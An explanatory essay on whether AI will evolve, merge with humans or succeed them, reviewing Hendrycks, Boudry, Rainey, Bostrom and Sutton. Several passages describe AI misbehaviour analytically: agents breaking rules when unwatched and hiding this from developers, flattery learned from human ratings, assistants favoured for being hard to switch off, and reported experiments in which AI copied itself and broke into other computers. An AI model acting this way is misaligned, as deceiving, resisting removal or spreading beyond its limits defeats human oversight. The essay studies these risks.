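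Merging with AI is meant to avoid the delay by letting people share in the machines' progress. Altman has used "merge" for anything from close friendship with a chatbot to uploading. The Nation argues that students who let AI write their essays are already merging with it in a small way, and that losing it might feel to them like reversible brain damage. But a student who can no longer write an essay unaided has come to depend on AI without becoming as capable as it is.

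Chess offers a precedent for merging people with machines. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people played with a computer's help. For some years such teams could beat computers playing alone, because human judgement made up for the machines' weaknesses. The programs then improved so much that the human partner had little to add. A merger would have the same problem, because only the artificial part would improve every few years. The person might keep a veto over the combined system's actions, which could be very valuable, but would understand those actions less and less.

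Uploaded minds could in principle keep up with AI, since they could run on faster computers and alter their own programs. But uploading requires such large advances in neuroscience and computing that highly capable AI will probably come first and do much of the research. Until people could match AI, they would depend on its goodwill or on their control over it.

Enhancement could therefore help people keep control mainly if governments or companies slowed AI for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to stop, has suggested using a pause to make people more intelligent, so that they can work out how to build AI safely. The idea is coherent, but a five-year pause would be too short for any genetic method, and a thirty-year pause would produce one generation of enhanced adults. If AI is not slowed, people who want to stay in charge will have to rely on laws, institutions and the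 design of the machines, with roughly the brains they have now.

### Agar and Habermas

Agar's main objection would apply even if enhancement were fast and safe. Agar argues that people value many things because they are human. A parent's love for a child, a friendship between equals and a hard-won marathon all depend on human needs and limits. Someone enhanced far beyond those limits might have a splendid life by posthuman standards but would no longer care about much of what now makes their life worth living. Agar accepts moderate enhancement but objects to enhancement this extreme.

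One reply is that growing up has the same effect. A six-year-old who loves building dens might be horrified to learn that she will one day lose interest in them, but she would be wrong to refuse to grow up. Agar can answer that childhood leads naturally to an adult human life and that we know from other people how it turns out, while nobody has yet become posthuman. That is a reason for caution more than for refusal, and it is weaker if people change slowly enough to stop when they dislike the results. It is also weaker if the change takes many generations, because no individual then has to give up what she loves.

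The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents designing their children. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he argued that people can regard their lives as their own, and one another as equals, partly because nobody chose their genes. A teenager can argue with her parents' hopes for her and reject them, but she can't do the same with genes they selected to make her a musician. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, since parents can reasonably assume that the child would consent.

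The obvious reply is that no child chooses her genes, whether they come from chance or from her parents. Habermas would say that another person's intention makes the difference, because it turns the child partly into that person's project. But parents also make permanent choices when they raise a child, such as which language she learns first, and we don't usually think these prevent her from leading her own life. Embryo selection adds a complication. If her parents had chosen another embryo, she would not have existed at all, so their choice did not make her more musical than she would otherwise have been.

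Habermas's worry is most convincing when applied to parents' expectations. A couple who paid for the cleverest of ten embryos may have trouble accepting an ordinary child, and by Karavani and colleagues' figures there is a good chance they will have one. That child could feel burdened by the parents' design even though it had hardly worked. The objection doesn't apply to adults who choose an implant or uploading for themselves, though they may still have to answer Agar.

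## Does AI itself evolve, and could it become part of human evolution?

AI systems already change far faster than human genes can. If natural selection acts on these systems, it could reshape them within a few years and give them traits that nobody designed. Butler suggested something similar about machines in 1863 but did not set out exact conditions. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, has set out such conditions for AI.

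### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. They will vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers adjust existing models and reuse data and training methods. Some systems will spread more than others, because more people adopt them and competitors imitate them. Hendrycks thinks resemblance from one version to the next is enough, so AI systems need not reproduce as animals do. Ideas in chemistry, for example, descend from ideas in alchemy, although ideas have no chromosomes.

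Web browsers are an example of this. Chrome attracted users with tabs, pop-up blocking and extensions, while Internet Explorer became known as slow and insecure. Microsoft issued its last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and turned to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even to its main rival.

Browsers met the three conditions without becoming dangerous, so Hendrycks also needs the premise that competition will favour selfish systems. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to. Male lions that kill another male's cubs are selfish in this sense, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner.

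Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also make money illegally. If it earns more, rivals will copy it. A firm is also less likely to switch off an assistant that many of its departments depend on than one it could easily do without. Over time, the assistants still running will tend to be the ones that are hard to remove, even if nobody wanted that. Hendrycks also doubts that the usual evolutionary sources of kindness would protect us. Animals help their relatives and return favours, but AI systems are not our relatives, and once they surpass us they may have little use for our favours.

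The argument draws on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation or version to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

- z is an individual's value for the trait, and Δz̄ is the change in the average.
- w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average number.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance between the two. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors.
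- E(wΔz) is the average difference between individuals and their successors, giving more weight to those that leave many.

In an invented example, ten per cent of the AI agents in an industry break rules when nobody is watching, so z is 1 for them and 0 for the rest. The rule-breakers leave an average of 1.2 successors each, compared with one for the other agents. The first term raises the rule-breakers' share to 11.8 per cent after one round and would raise it to about 41 per cent after ten.

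If developers catch half of the rule-breakers' successors before release and retrain them to be honest, the second term becomes negative and the share falls to 5.9 per cent in the first round. If they caught only 15 per cent, the share would stay at 10 per cent. Natural selection in Lewontin's sense operates in all these cases, so showing that AI meets his conditions does not show that it will become selfish. That depends on whether rule-breakers have more successors and how often developers catch them.

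### Breeding or blind selection?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, first released in 2024, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but compare it to dog breeding. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet many breeds became gentle because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, whereas AI models are almost completely domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. It did not arise from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed to survive.

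Boudry and Friederich add that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, individuals inherit small, undirected changes from their parents, and no one plans the result. AI engineers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from competitors, so lineages mix. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) also distinguishes Darwinian selection among existing AI variants from "Lamarckian" evolution, in which new models inherit what earlier ones learned, and from evolution in which AI agents direct the search for improvements.

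Domestication does not make a system safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Breeders also get results they did not intend. They bred bulldogs for flat faces, and many bulldogs now struggle to breathe. Similarly, people often prefer answers that agree with them, so a company that trains AI on their ratings can end up with an AI that flatters them. Hendrycks expects this because an AI can spread by appearing useful, whether or not it is. The breeding analogy is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will acquire a drive for dominance by default, but a much weaker reason to expect that we will like the AI we breed.

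Hendrycks thinks market competition has already made AI less safe. People could read the rules of the chess computer Deep Blue, but developers gave up that transparency for better-performing systems that no one fully understands. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous and governments set standards. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

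The comparison with aviation supports Boudry and Friederich's argument only if customers and regulators can see the harm. A plane crash is public within hours and kills the airline's own customers, but an AI agent that secretly cheats a third party may satisfy its owner for years. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has far more uses and can fail in far more ways.

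A clever AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with a reason to hide selfish motives must already have them, so hiding cannot explain where they came from. This is a fair reply to an argument about evolution, but selfish motives could also come from elsewhere, such as a mistake in training, and deception would then protect them. In the example above, the rule-breakers would spread if they hid well enough that developers caught fewer than 15 per cent of them.

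### When would AI go feral?

Animals that escape human control and breed on their own are called feral. Boudry and Friederich say AI would become feral if systems copied themselves without human supervision. Blind selection could then begin if the copies differed in ways they passed on and competed for something scarce, such as computing time or money. Most computer viruses spread without evolving, because their copies are identical. An AI that redesigned itself would not undergo blind selection either, because it would choose its changes with some foresight. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that a long, unsupervised contest among AI systems would be very dangerous.

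In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray ran such a contest on a small scale in a program called Tierra. Short pieces of code copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processing time. Some soon evolved into parasites, which used other programs' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Some of their hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Ray had written none of these strategies. He kept the programs inside a simulated computer so they could not spread to other machines.

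In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI was moving closer to such conditions. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction and define success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the more successful versions produce further versions. But Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that people chose the programming tests that determine which agents succeed, which makes it an unusual kind of breeding.

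Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. Farmers selected cattle for milk and meat, not for the intelligence that might have let them outwit farmers, but developers select AI largely for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess programs have become vastly better than people without becoming harder to control. This is a weak reply, because a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. *The Selfish Machine?* itself says that companies will have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation, and those are the systems Müller and his co-authors worry about.

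Boudry has a better answer to the objection that nobody is in charge when anyone can download and modify a model. Nobody was in charge of medieval dog breeding either, and because thousands of people bred dogs for different purposes, it was less likely that all dogs would develop the same bad trait. But some people want AI that can get past security filters, so they are selecting for the ability to escape control, and if they succeed, their intentions may not matter much afterwards.

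In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution, but it meets one of the requirements for evolution. They also warn that developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and will therefore miss rare failures. If a system does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a thousand random tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it.

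Attempts to remove feral AI could make the problem worse, as antibiotics do when they leave resistant bacteria alive. Boudry accepts this and thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which tame AI helps hunt feral AI. So he and his critics disagree mainly about how soon AI could go feral and how bad that would be. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. Without one, neither side can say clearly how close AI is to that point.

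### AI as part of the human environment

AI could also change human evolution without evolving itself. Natural selection on an organism depends partly on the species around it, including its predators, parasites and partners. In a 2024 paper in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, of UNSW Sydney, used such relationships to think about AI. In an article republished by Worldcrunch, he described the paper and warned that it involved considerable speculation and could easily be wrong.

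Computers already remember things for us, and Brooks suggests that human brains could shrink if AI takes over more of this work. He believes that brains have already shrunk over recent millennia as writing and shared knowledge reduced the need to remember. Anthropologists dispute whether this shrinkage happened. One team claimed that brains shrank about 3,000 years ago, but another reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such change.

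Even if a large memory became unnecessary, brains would not shrink unless people with smaller brains left more descendants. Brooks mentions safer births as a benefit of smaller heads, but caesareans have weakened that advantage, especially in rich countries, where many people also use AI.

Brooks uses social media to show how a partner can become a parasite. It began as a useful way to keep in touch and now takes time that many users need for sleep and friends. If this affected how many children people had, their descendants might evolve to resist distraction or to stay calm when they read enraging posts. He also thinks AI companions could make people warier of strangers on a screen, or less lonely without human company. These predictions differ, and he offers no measurements that would favour one over another.

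Another model is the domestication of the dog. Around 30,000 years ago, people chased away or killed the most nervous and aggressive wolves near their camps. Calmer wolves survived and had calmer cubs, though nobody was trying to create a new animal. AI might shape people just as unintentionally, but it would have to affect how many children they have, not just how well they are rewarded. If hiring software preferred obedient applicants, they might earn more, but in the British data people whose genes predicted higher earnings tended to have fewer children.

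The breeder's equation implies that such effects would be slow. If people have two children on average, and those who are one standard deviation more attached to AI companions have 0.1 fewer, the selection differential is −0.05 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.3, average attachment would fall by 0.015 standard deviations per generation, or about 0.03 in 50 years and 0.27 in 500. Steady selection for centuries is unlikely, however, because the companions would change many times during a single generation, and a new design might attract different people or make it easier to raise a family.

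AI may much sooner affect who has children with whom. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists partner choice among the parts of life that AI already influences. If dating apps pair people of similar education more often than they would have paired up on their own, genetic differences between families will grow, even if no genetic variant becomes more common. Researchers could test this within one generation by comparing couples who met through such apps with couples who did not.

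### The model for a merger

Some biologists think people and AI could become parts of one evolving unit. Their main model for this is the origin of the complex cells that make up animals, plants and fungi.

Roughly two billion years ago, two kinds of microbe formed a partnership in which a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks much like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. Over many generations the bacterium's descendants lost most of their genes, many of which moved into the host's DNA. Those descendants are now mitochondria, which supply the cell with most of its energy. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, while most free-living bacteria have thousands.

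Mitochondria and their host cell became one individual because they could no longer reproduce without each other. A cell with efficient mitochondria may leave more daughter cells, which inherit both the nucleus and the mitochondria, so selection acts on the combination. Their merger was an evolutionary transition in individuality, which Waring and Wood think human groups may also be going through.

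In September 2025 Paul Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg suggested that humans and AI might together become a new evolutionary individual. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces the opening of their essay, in which they imagine an AI that is spread throughout society and does not copy itself. It would advise people and coordinate their activities while learning from them. Humans would supply reproduction and energy, and the AI would become the centre for information.

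Dependence on AI is easy to observe, but it is not enough for a transition. Most people in rich countries would soon be in serious trouble without electricity, yet nobody thinks that people and power stations form an organism. Rainey and Hochberg have to show how the combination of humans and AI could have descendants.

### Rainey's three routes

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) examines three ways this might happen. "Autogenic" means that the new component comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from human work, rather than beginning as a separate species. The table applies the tests of variation, reproduction and inheritance to the human–AI pair itself.

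| | Persistent AI that does not reproduce | AI lineages that reproduce | AI passed from parents to children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pair vary? | Yes, since people use AI in different ways | Yes | Yes, if different families have different AI |
| Does the pair reproduce? | No, only the human does | Only if both partners' offspring stay together | Yes, whenever a child receives an AI derived from its parents' AI |
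| Is the pair inherited? | No | Only if the partnership itself passes to the next generation | Yes, for as long as the rule of transmission holds |

Today's chatbots are closest to the persistent kind. Companies retrain them, and later versions keep many of the improvements, but the systems do not have offspring. They can still affect which people have children. Rainey imagines an extreme case in which a society allows people to reproduce only when paired with a particular AI. Even then, only the humans would have descendants, so the pair would not be a full evolutionary individual. This weakens the argument of the 2025 essay, in which the AI did not reproduce either. By Rainey's later test, such a system could prepare the way for a transition but not complete one.

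AI lineages that reproduce could become partners with humans in much the same way as the two ancient microbes did with each other. Each side would begin with its own interests, and the partnership would last only if neither side gained by cheating. Soybean plants, for example, cut the oxygen supply to root bacteria that fail to provide them with nitrogen. People might similarly abandon an AI that served them badly, if they could detect the problem and manage without the AI. But this route starts with AI that copies itself and evolves, which Boudry and Müller both want to prevent. Such AI could become either a stable partner or a parasite.

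Rainey considers inheritance from parents the clearest candidate, and it does not require AI that reproduces by itself. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already proposed that people could copy algorithms from the parents' devices to their child's device. If one family's AI were good at noticing early signs of illness, children who inherited it along with their parents' genes would stay healthier and have more children, who would inherit it too. That AI and the family's genes would then become more common together. Selection could also favour people who worked well with the AI they inherited, and over many generations people and AI might become unable to do without each other.

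Keeping the AI in the family would be difficult. Phones and accounts sometimes pass from parents to children, but people replace them whenever something better appears. A company can also update every customer's AI on the same day, which removes the differences between families that selection acts on. The parents' model will probably be obsolete long before their children grow up. The personal part could last, such as the AI's memory of the family and its habits of giving advice. But even preserving that would take strong customs or laws, because teenagers who dislike the family's AI will look for another.

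Rainey also describes a version involving businesses, which could happen much faster. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not normally have offspring that resemble them. If a firm's AI contained its training methods, accumulated knowledge and ways of making decisions, someone could copy it to another city, where the copy would recruit staff and build a similar firm. Restaurant chains already do something like this with manuals and managers. Markets would then favour firms whose AI was good at founding more firms, and these firms would tend to hire and keep people who followed its instructions.

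This is a plausible way for AI-run organisations to evolve, but it isn't clearly a merger with humanity. Employees' reproduction isn't tied to their firm's, just as citizens' reproduction isn't tied to their state's, so the firm might evolve a great deal while the people in it stayed genetically the same.

Rainey does not predict that any of this will happen. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) presents the work as a way to recognise such a transition, which people might miss because they are used to thinking of AI as a tool. The new unit would not necessarily have a mind of its own. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that something with properties of an evolutionary individual could still need further organisation to be a cognitive one. People could therefore become parts of such a unit without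 sharing thoughts with an AI or gaining the merged minds that Altman and Kurzweil hope for.

### Could humans become the mitochondria?

Rainey warns that starting a transition does not guarantee control of the result. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the complex cell, while the bacterium became a source of energy under the nucleus's control. If selection came to act on humans and AI together, it would favour whatever arrangement left the most descendants, regardless of which had invented the other. AI might coordinate the whole because it handled information better, and humans might be essential but subordinate.

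Mitochondria have in one sense done extremely well. They live in almost every complex organism on Earth, and are far more numerous than if their ancestors had stayed outside other cells. Hochberg, quoted by the Max Planck Institute, says that such a transition need not be threatening, because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But stability benefits the larger individual, and people, unlike mitochondria, care about running their own lives. If ten billion well-fed people decided nothing important, humans would have succeeded in evolutionary terms, but many of them would have lost something they value.

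The comparison also makes subordination look more gradual and more biological than it might be. The bacterium lost its independence as its descendants lost genes over a vast number of generations, but people could lose their independence within a few decades, without any genetic change, by handing over decisions and forgetting how to make them. They could also take some of those decisions back, at least while they still had the skills and legal power to do so. This is a reason to pay more attention to who controls AI now than to how selection might change a human–AI pair over thousands of years.

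AI does not end evolution in any of these accounts. Brooks expects it to change which people leave descendants, and Rainey asks whether it could change what counts as a descendant. Boudry and Friederich come closest to predicting an end. They suspect that the long dominance of blind natural selection is ending, and they expect intelligent beings to plan more and more of the changes once left to chance. But planned breeding is still evolution, and it would avoid the outcome Bostrom fears from unguided competition only if the planners cared about the same things we do.

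## Is succession by AI inevitable?

Boudry and Friederich expect intelligent planning to replace blind selection, but they leave open who will do the planning. Richard Sutton thinks AI systems or people enhanced by AI will do it. In the September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued in four steps that this is inevitable.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
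2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, so the two men disagreed only about how people should respond. Sutton also said that succession could turn out well or badly.

### The age of design

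Sutton sees succession as part of the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. He calls living things replicators because they can copy themselves without understanding how they work, as when parents have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Sutton thinks a fourth great stage is now beginning, in which people design intelligent machines that they understand and can therefore change as they like. Those machines would design others, and replication might end.

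Modern AI does not fit this description well. Engineers design how a system learns, but its abilities come from training, and nobody fully understands the result. Sutton's own essay "The Bitter Lesson" suggests that this will continue, since it observes that methods which rely on learning and computing power keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. The makers of such an AI could understand it no better than parents understand their child.

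Replication might not end either. Sutton told Patel that an AI might send out copies of itself to study other subjects and then absorb what they learned. He warned that this information could contain viruses or hidden goals that would take over the original. Minds that copy themselves are still replicators, and natural selection could act on them if their copies change.

A series of past stages also does not show that another must follow. Bostrom asks us to suppose that life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, before any intelligent observers appeared. Observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken rise from simple cells to themselves. Our past would look much the same whether such a rise was nearly certain or extremely rare, so we cannot infer from it that the next stage is assured.

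### Can researchers build something more intelligent than people?

For succession to happen, researchers only have to build something more capable than people, and recent evidence makes it hard to doubt that they can. Sutton also expects them to understand intelligence, but succession does not require this.

In November 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of this number. The estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work.

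People still lead the research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the rise may have come from changes in which tasks researchers handed over.

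OpenAI's agents have contributed less to ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026), the researchers responsible for the first phase of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

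These figures are better evidence of when superintelligence might arrive than of whether it will. If it were ten years away at the old pace, it would be 7.7 years away at 1.3 times that pace, five at double and 3.3 at triple. Research could also speed up further or run into an obstacle. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress but had little confidence in that finding.

Sutton told Patel that large language models, the technology behind both companies' systems, lack real goals and imitate people instead of learning from experience. He expected other methods to overtake them. If language models do lead to superintelligence, his conclusion will have come true, but not by the route he expected.

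There is also no obvious technical reason for progress to end at human level. AlphaGo could already beat the best human Go players when its successor, AlphaZero, surpassed it. If researchers stop near human level in other fields, they will probably do so because they choose to or because somebody makes them.

### Could anyone stop them?

Sutton is right that nobody speaks for the whole of humanity, but people have held back technologies without a world government. For example, many countries ban pregnancies with edited embryos. AI is much harder to hold back because it promises far more money and military power, but these bans show that separate governments can reach similar decisions without agreeing on how to run the world.

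AI companies have shown some restraint. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also said that it does not know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI.

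On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

Anthropic's doubled pace shows that a company can be moving fast even when its leader asks everyone to slow down. That figure describes the whole year since October 2025, so we can't use it to judge the effect of Amodei's call. METR collected its evidence between mid-August and late October, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

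Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts in which technology follows its own path. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He expects AI to divide people into groups that depend on it and groups that it has harmed, and he thinks open conflict between them could change how AI develops. Rules also differ between the United States, the European Union and China, so AI may spread at different speeds and in different forms.

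Jedlička's historical examples offer only modest support for the idea that resistance can stop a technology. The Luddites broke machines in English textile workshops in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but both kinds of machine spread. Screenwriters in the United States had more success in 2023, when they went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI, but they sought to change the terms on which studios used it, which is easier than stopping the technology.

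Sutton could accept that people can delay superintelligence but still argue that they can't prevent it for ever. If a worldwide ban had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. However, the yearly risk might not stay constant, since governments might get better at enforcing the ban, or researchers might find a way to build superintelligence that stays under human control. Even a century's delay would matter a great deal to everyone who lived during it.

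### Does intelligence bring power?

The most intelligent people are often not the most powerful. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not get to decide how governments used it. An AI could likewise be brilliant and still have no money, legal rights or access to machinery beyond what people gave it.

Sutton could answer that the differences among people are too small to be strong evidence. The gap between humans and chimpanzees is much larger, and chimpanzees now survive only where humans leave them room. Humans gained that position partly through cooperation and shared knowledge, but a superintelligence would start with most of our knowledge and could cooperate with its own copies. A superintelligence that wanted power could therefore probably get it, though this doesn't show that it would want power.

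In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could gain power without wanting it. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Governments need people to pay taxes and staff their armies, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, companies and states that kept using people would fall behind those that switched to AI.

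This could happen even if every AI did what it was told. A manager lets an AI choose suppliers because it gets better prices, and a minister lets one draft laws because it is quicker. Each decision makes sense on its own, but together they leave people with little influence over the economy or the state. People might still be rich, at least for a while. In the worst case, AI would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities.

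Attempts to fix one part of this problem can make another part worse. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and his co-authors compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Norway, however, has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. This suggests that the drift is not automatic and that it matters whether people secure their rights before or after they lose their economic importance.

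Kulveit and colleagues thus provide a better argument for Sutton's last step than he did, but they want people to resist. They suggest measuring how many major business decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They admit that limits on AI will probably be stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get round a rule the more profit it costs them. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They still believe intervention is possible, and nothing in their argument shows that the present incentives must last.

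Jedlička objects that they describe people as drifting towards disaster without resisting. The objection is partly unfair, since they discuss protest at some length and explain why AI surveillance and automated police could make it fail. But their explanation applies mainly once governments have such tools, and people could organise before then.

### Bostrom's opposite conclusion

Bostrom described a more extreme version of this process in 2004. In his first scenario, people upload their minds and then replace their own mental abilities with programs they buy, first for tasks such as arithmetic and language and eventually for personal decisions. More efficient competitors displace uploads that insist on doing everything themselves. In the end there may be no complete minds left, only specialised parts trading with one another. Such a society could be very rich and technologically advanced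 but contain nobody conscious to enjoy it.

The workers in his second scenario are conscious but do only repetitive work. Today economies can grow faster than populations because people have fewer children than they could afford, and children take many years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. Without limits on copying, their numbers would grow until each earned barely enough to keep running, and those that spent time on friendship or music would lose out to those that didn't.

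Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he argues that if competition stops favouring the things we value, only coordination could save them. Laws and taxes can change which kinds of agent succeed. A government could, for example, tax the outsourcing of mental abilities and use the money to support complete, conscious minds. But if only one country did this, less scrupulous countries would outcompete it. Bostrom therefore thinks the world would need a singleton, his term for a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced.

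Sutton and Bostrom agree that, if nobody coordinates, the most competitive agents will end up in charge. Sutton takes the lack of coordination as a given and concludes that we should accept the result, while Bostrom sees it as the problem to solve. He observes that human societies have tended to cooperate on larger and larger scales, and suggests that the trend could end in a singleton.

That is a weak extrapolation, because the number of independent countries has grown greatly since 1945. A singleton could also be a terrible dictatorship, with no rival left to oppose it. But Sutton's argument requires coordination to be impossible, not just difficult or dangerous, and a description of the present world cannot establish that.

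Bostrom also gives a reason to doubt that coordination has to be complete. When two species compete for the same food, the less efficient one usually dies out. But intelligent agents can make alliances, so a less efficient group might join the winning side in return for lasting protection. Humans might keep a secure place this way even if they were not the most capable agents, though they would need something to offer and a way to hold their allies to the bargain.

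### Why inevitability appeals

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, explains why people might believe succession is inevitable whether or not it is. Someone who builds advanced AI probably knows the argument that it could escape human control, and probably also wants to be a good person, which creates discomfort. Believing that succession will happen anyway can ease this discomfort, because it means the builder is not responsible for succession and is on the winning side of history. Kulveit expects the discomfort to be greatest, and the belief most attractive, among people closest to the work.

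This account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no measurements to support it. A survey could test it by asking whether people who both build AI and fear it are more likely to call succession inevitable than equally well-informed people who do neither. The account may also fit some believers better than others. Sutton, for example, doesn't seem to be trying to quiet his fears. He told Patel that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad.

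Explaining why a belief spreads does not refute it, and opponents of succession have comforting beliefs too, such as that AI is easy to stop. Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but he sets aside the question of its truth and puts his counterarguments in an appendix. His explanation does affect how much weight to give expert opinion, because agreement among many AI developers that succession is inevitable is weaker evidence if they all have the same reason to want to believe it.

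The belief can also help to make itself true. Jedlička compares such beliefs to a run on a bank, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Imagine two AI companies that must each decide whether to pause, with these invented values for the first company:

| | The other company pauses | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| The first company pauses | 3 | 0 |
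| The first company races | 2 | 1 |

If the first company expects the other to pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pausing is therefore better when p is above one half. Both companies would prefer a joint pause, but if each is convinced that the other will race, both will race and their forecasts will look correct. Persuading them that a pause is possible could alone bring one about.

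If racing while the other company pauses were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the other company did. Persuasion would then fail, and only an enforceable agreement or a law could stop the race. The support for Amodei's call suggests that some companies don't think racing is always better, but companies that do would probably also support the call if they wanted their rivals to slow down.

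### From "it will happen" to "we should not resist"

Even if Sutton is right and some form of succession is certain, it does not follow that people should welcome it. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the outcome good.

Even if succession were inevitable, it would not follow that resistance was pointless. Everyone dies eventually, yet a doctor who gives a patient ten more healthy years has done something worthwhile. Sutton would also have to show that people cannot affect when succession happens, what form it takes or how the successors treat us, and he doesn't attempt this. His conclusion covers both enhanced humans and AI systems, so people could accept it and still work hard to bring about one and prevent the other.

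Sutton gives other reasons for accepting succession. He told Patel that most people already have little influence over world events, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants. People who insist on different futures will come into conflict, so he thinks they do better to concentrate on their own lives. This is sensible advice about many things, but a company that builds a superintelligence also imposes a future on everyone else, so it is odd to call only the people who object aggressive.

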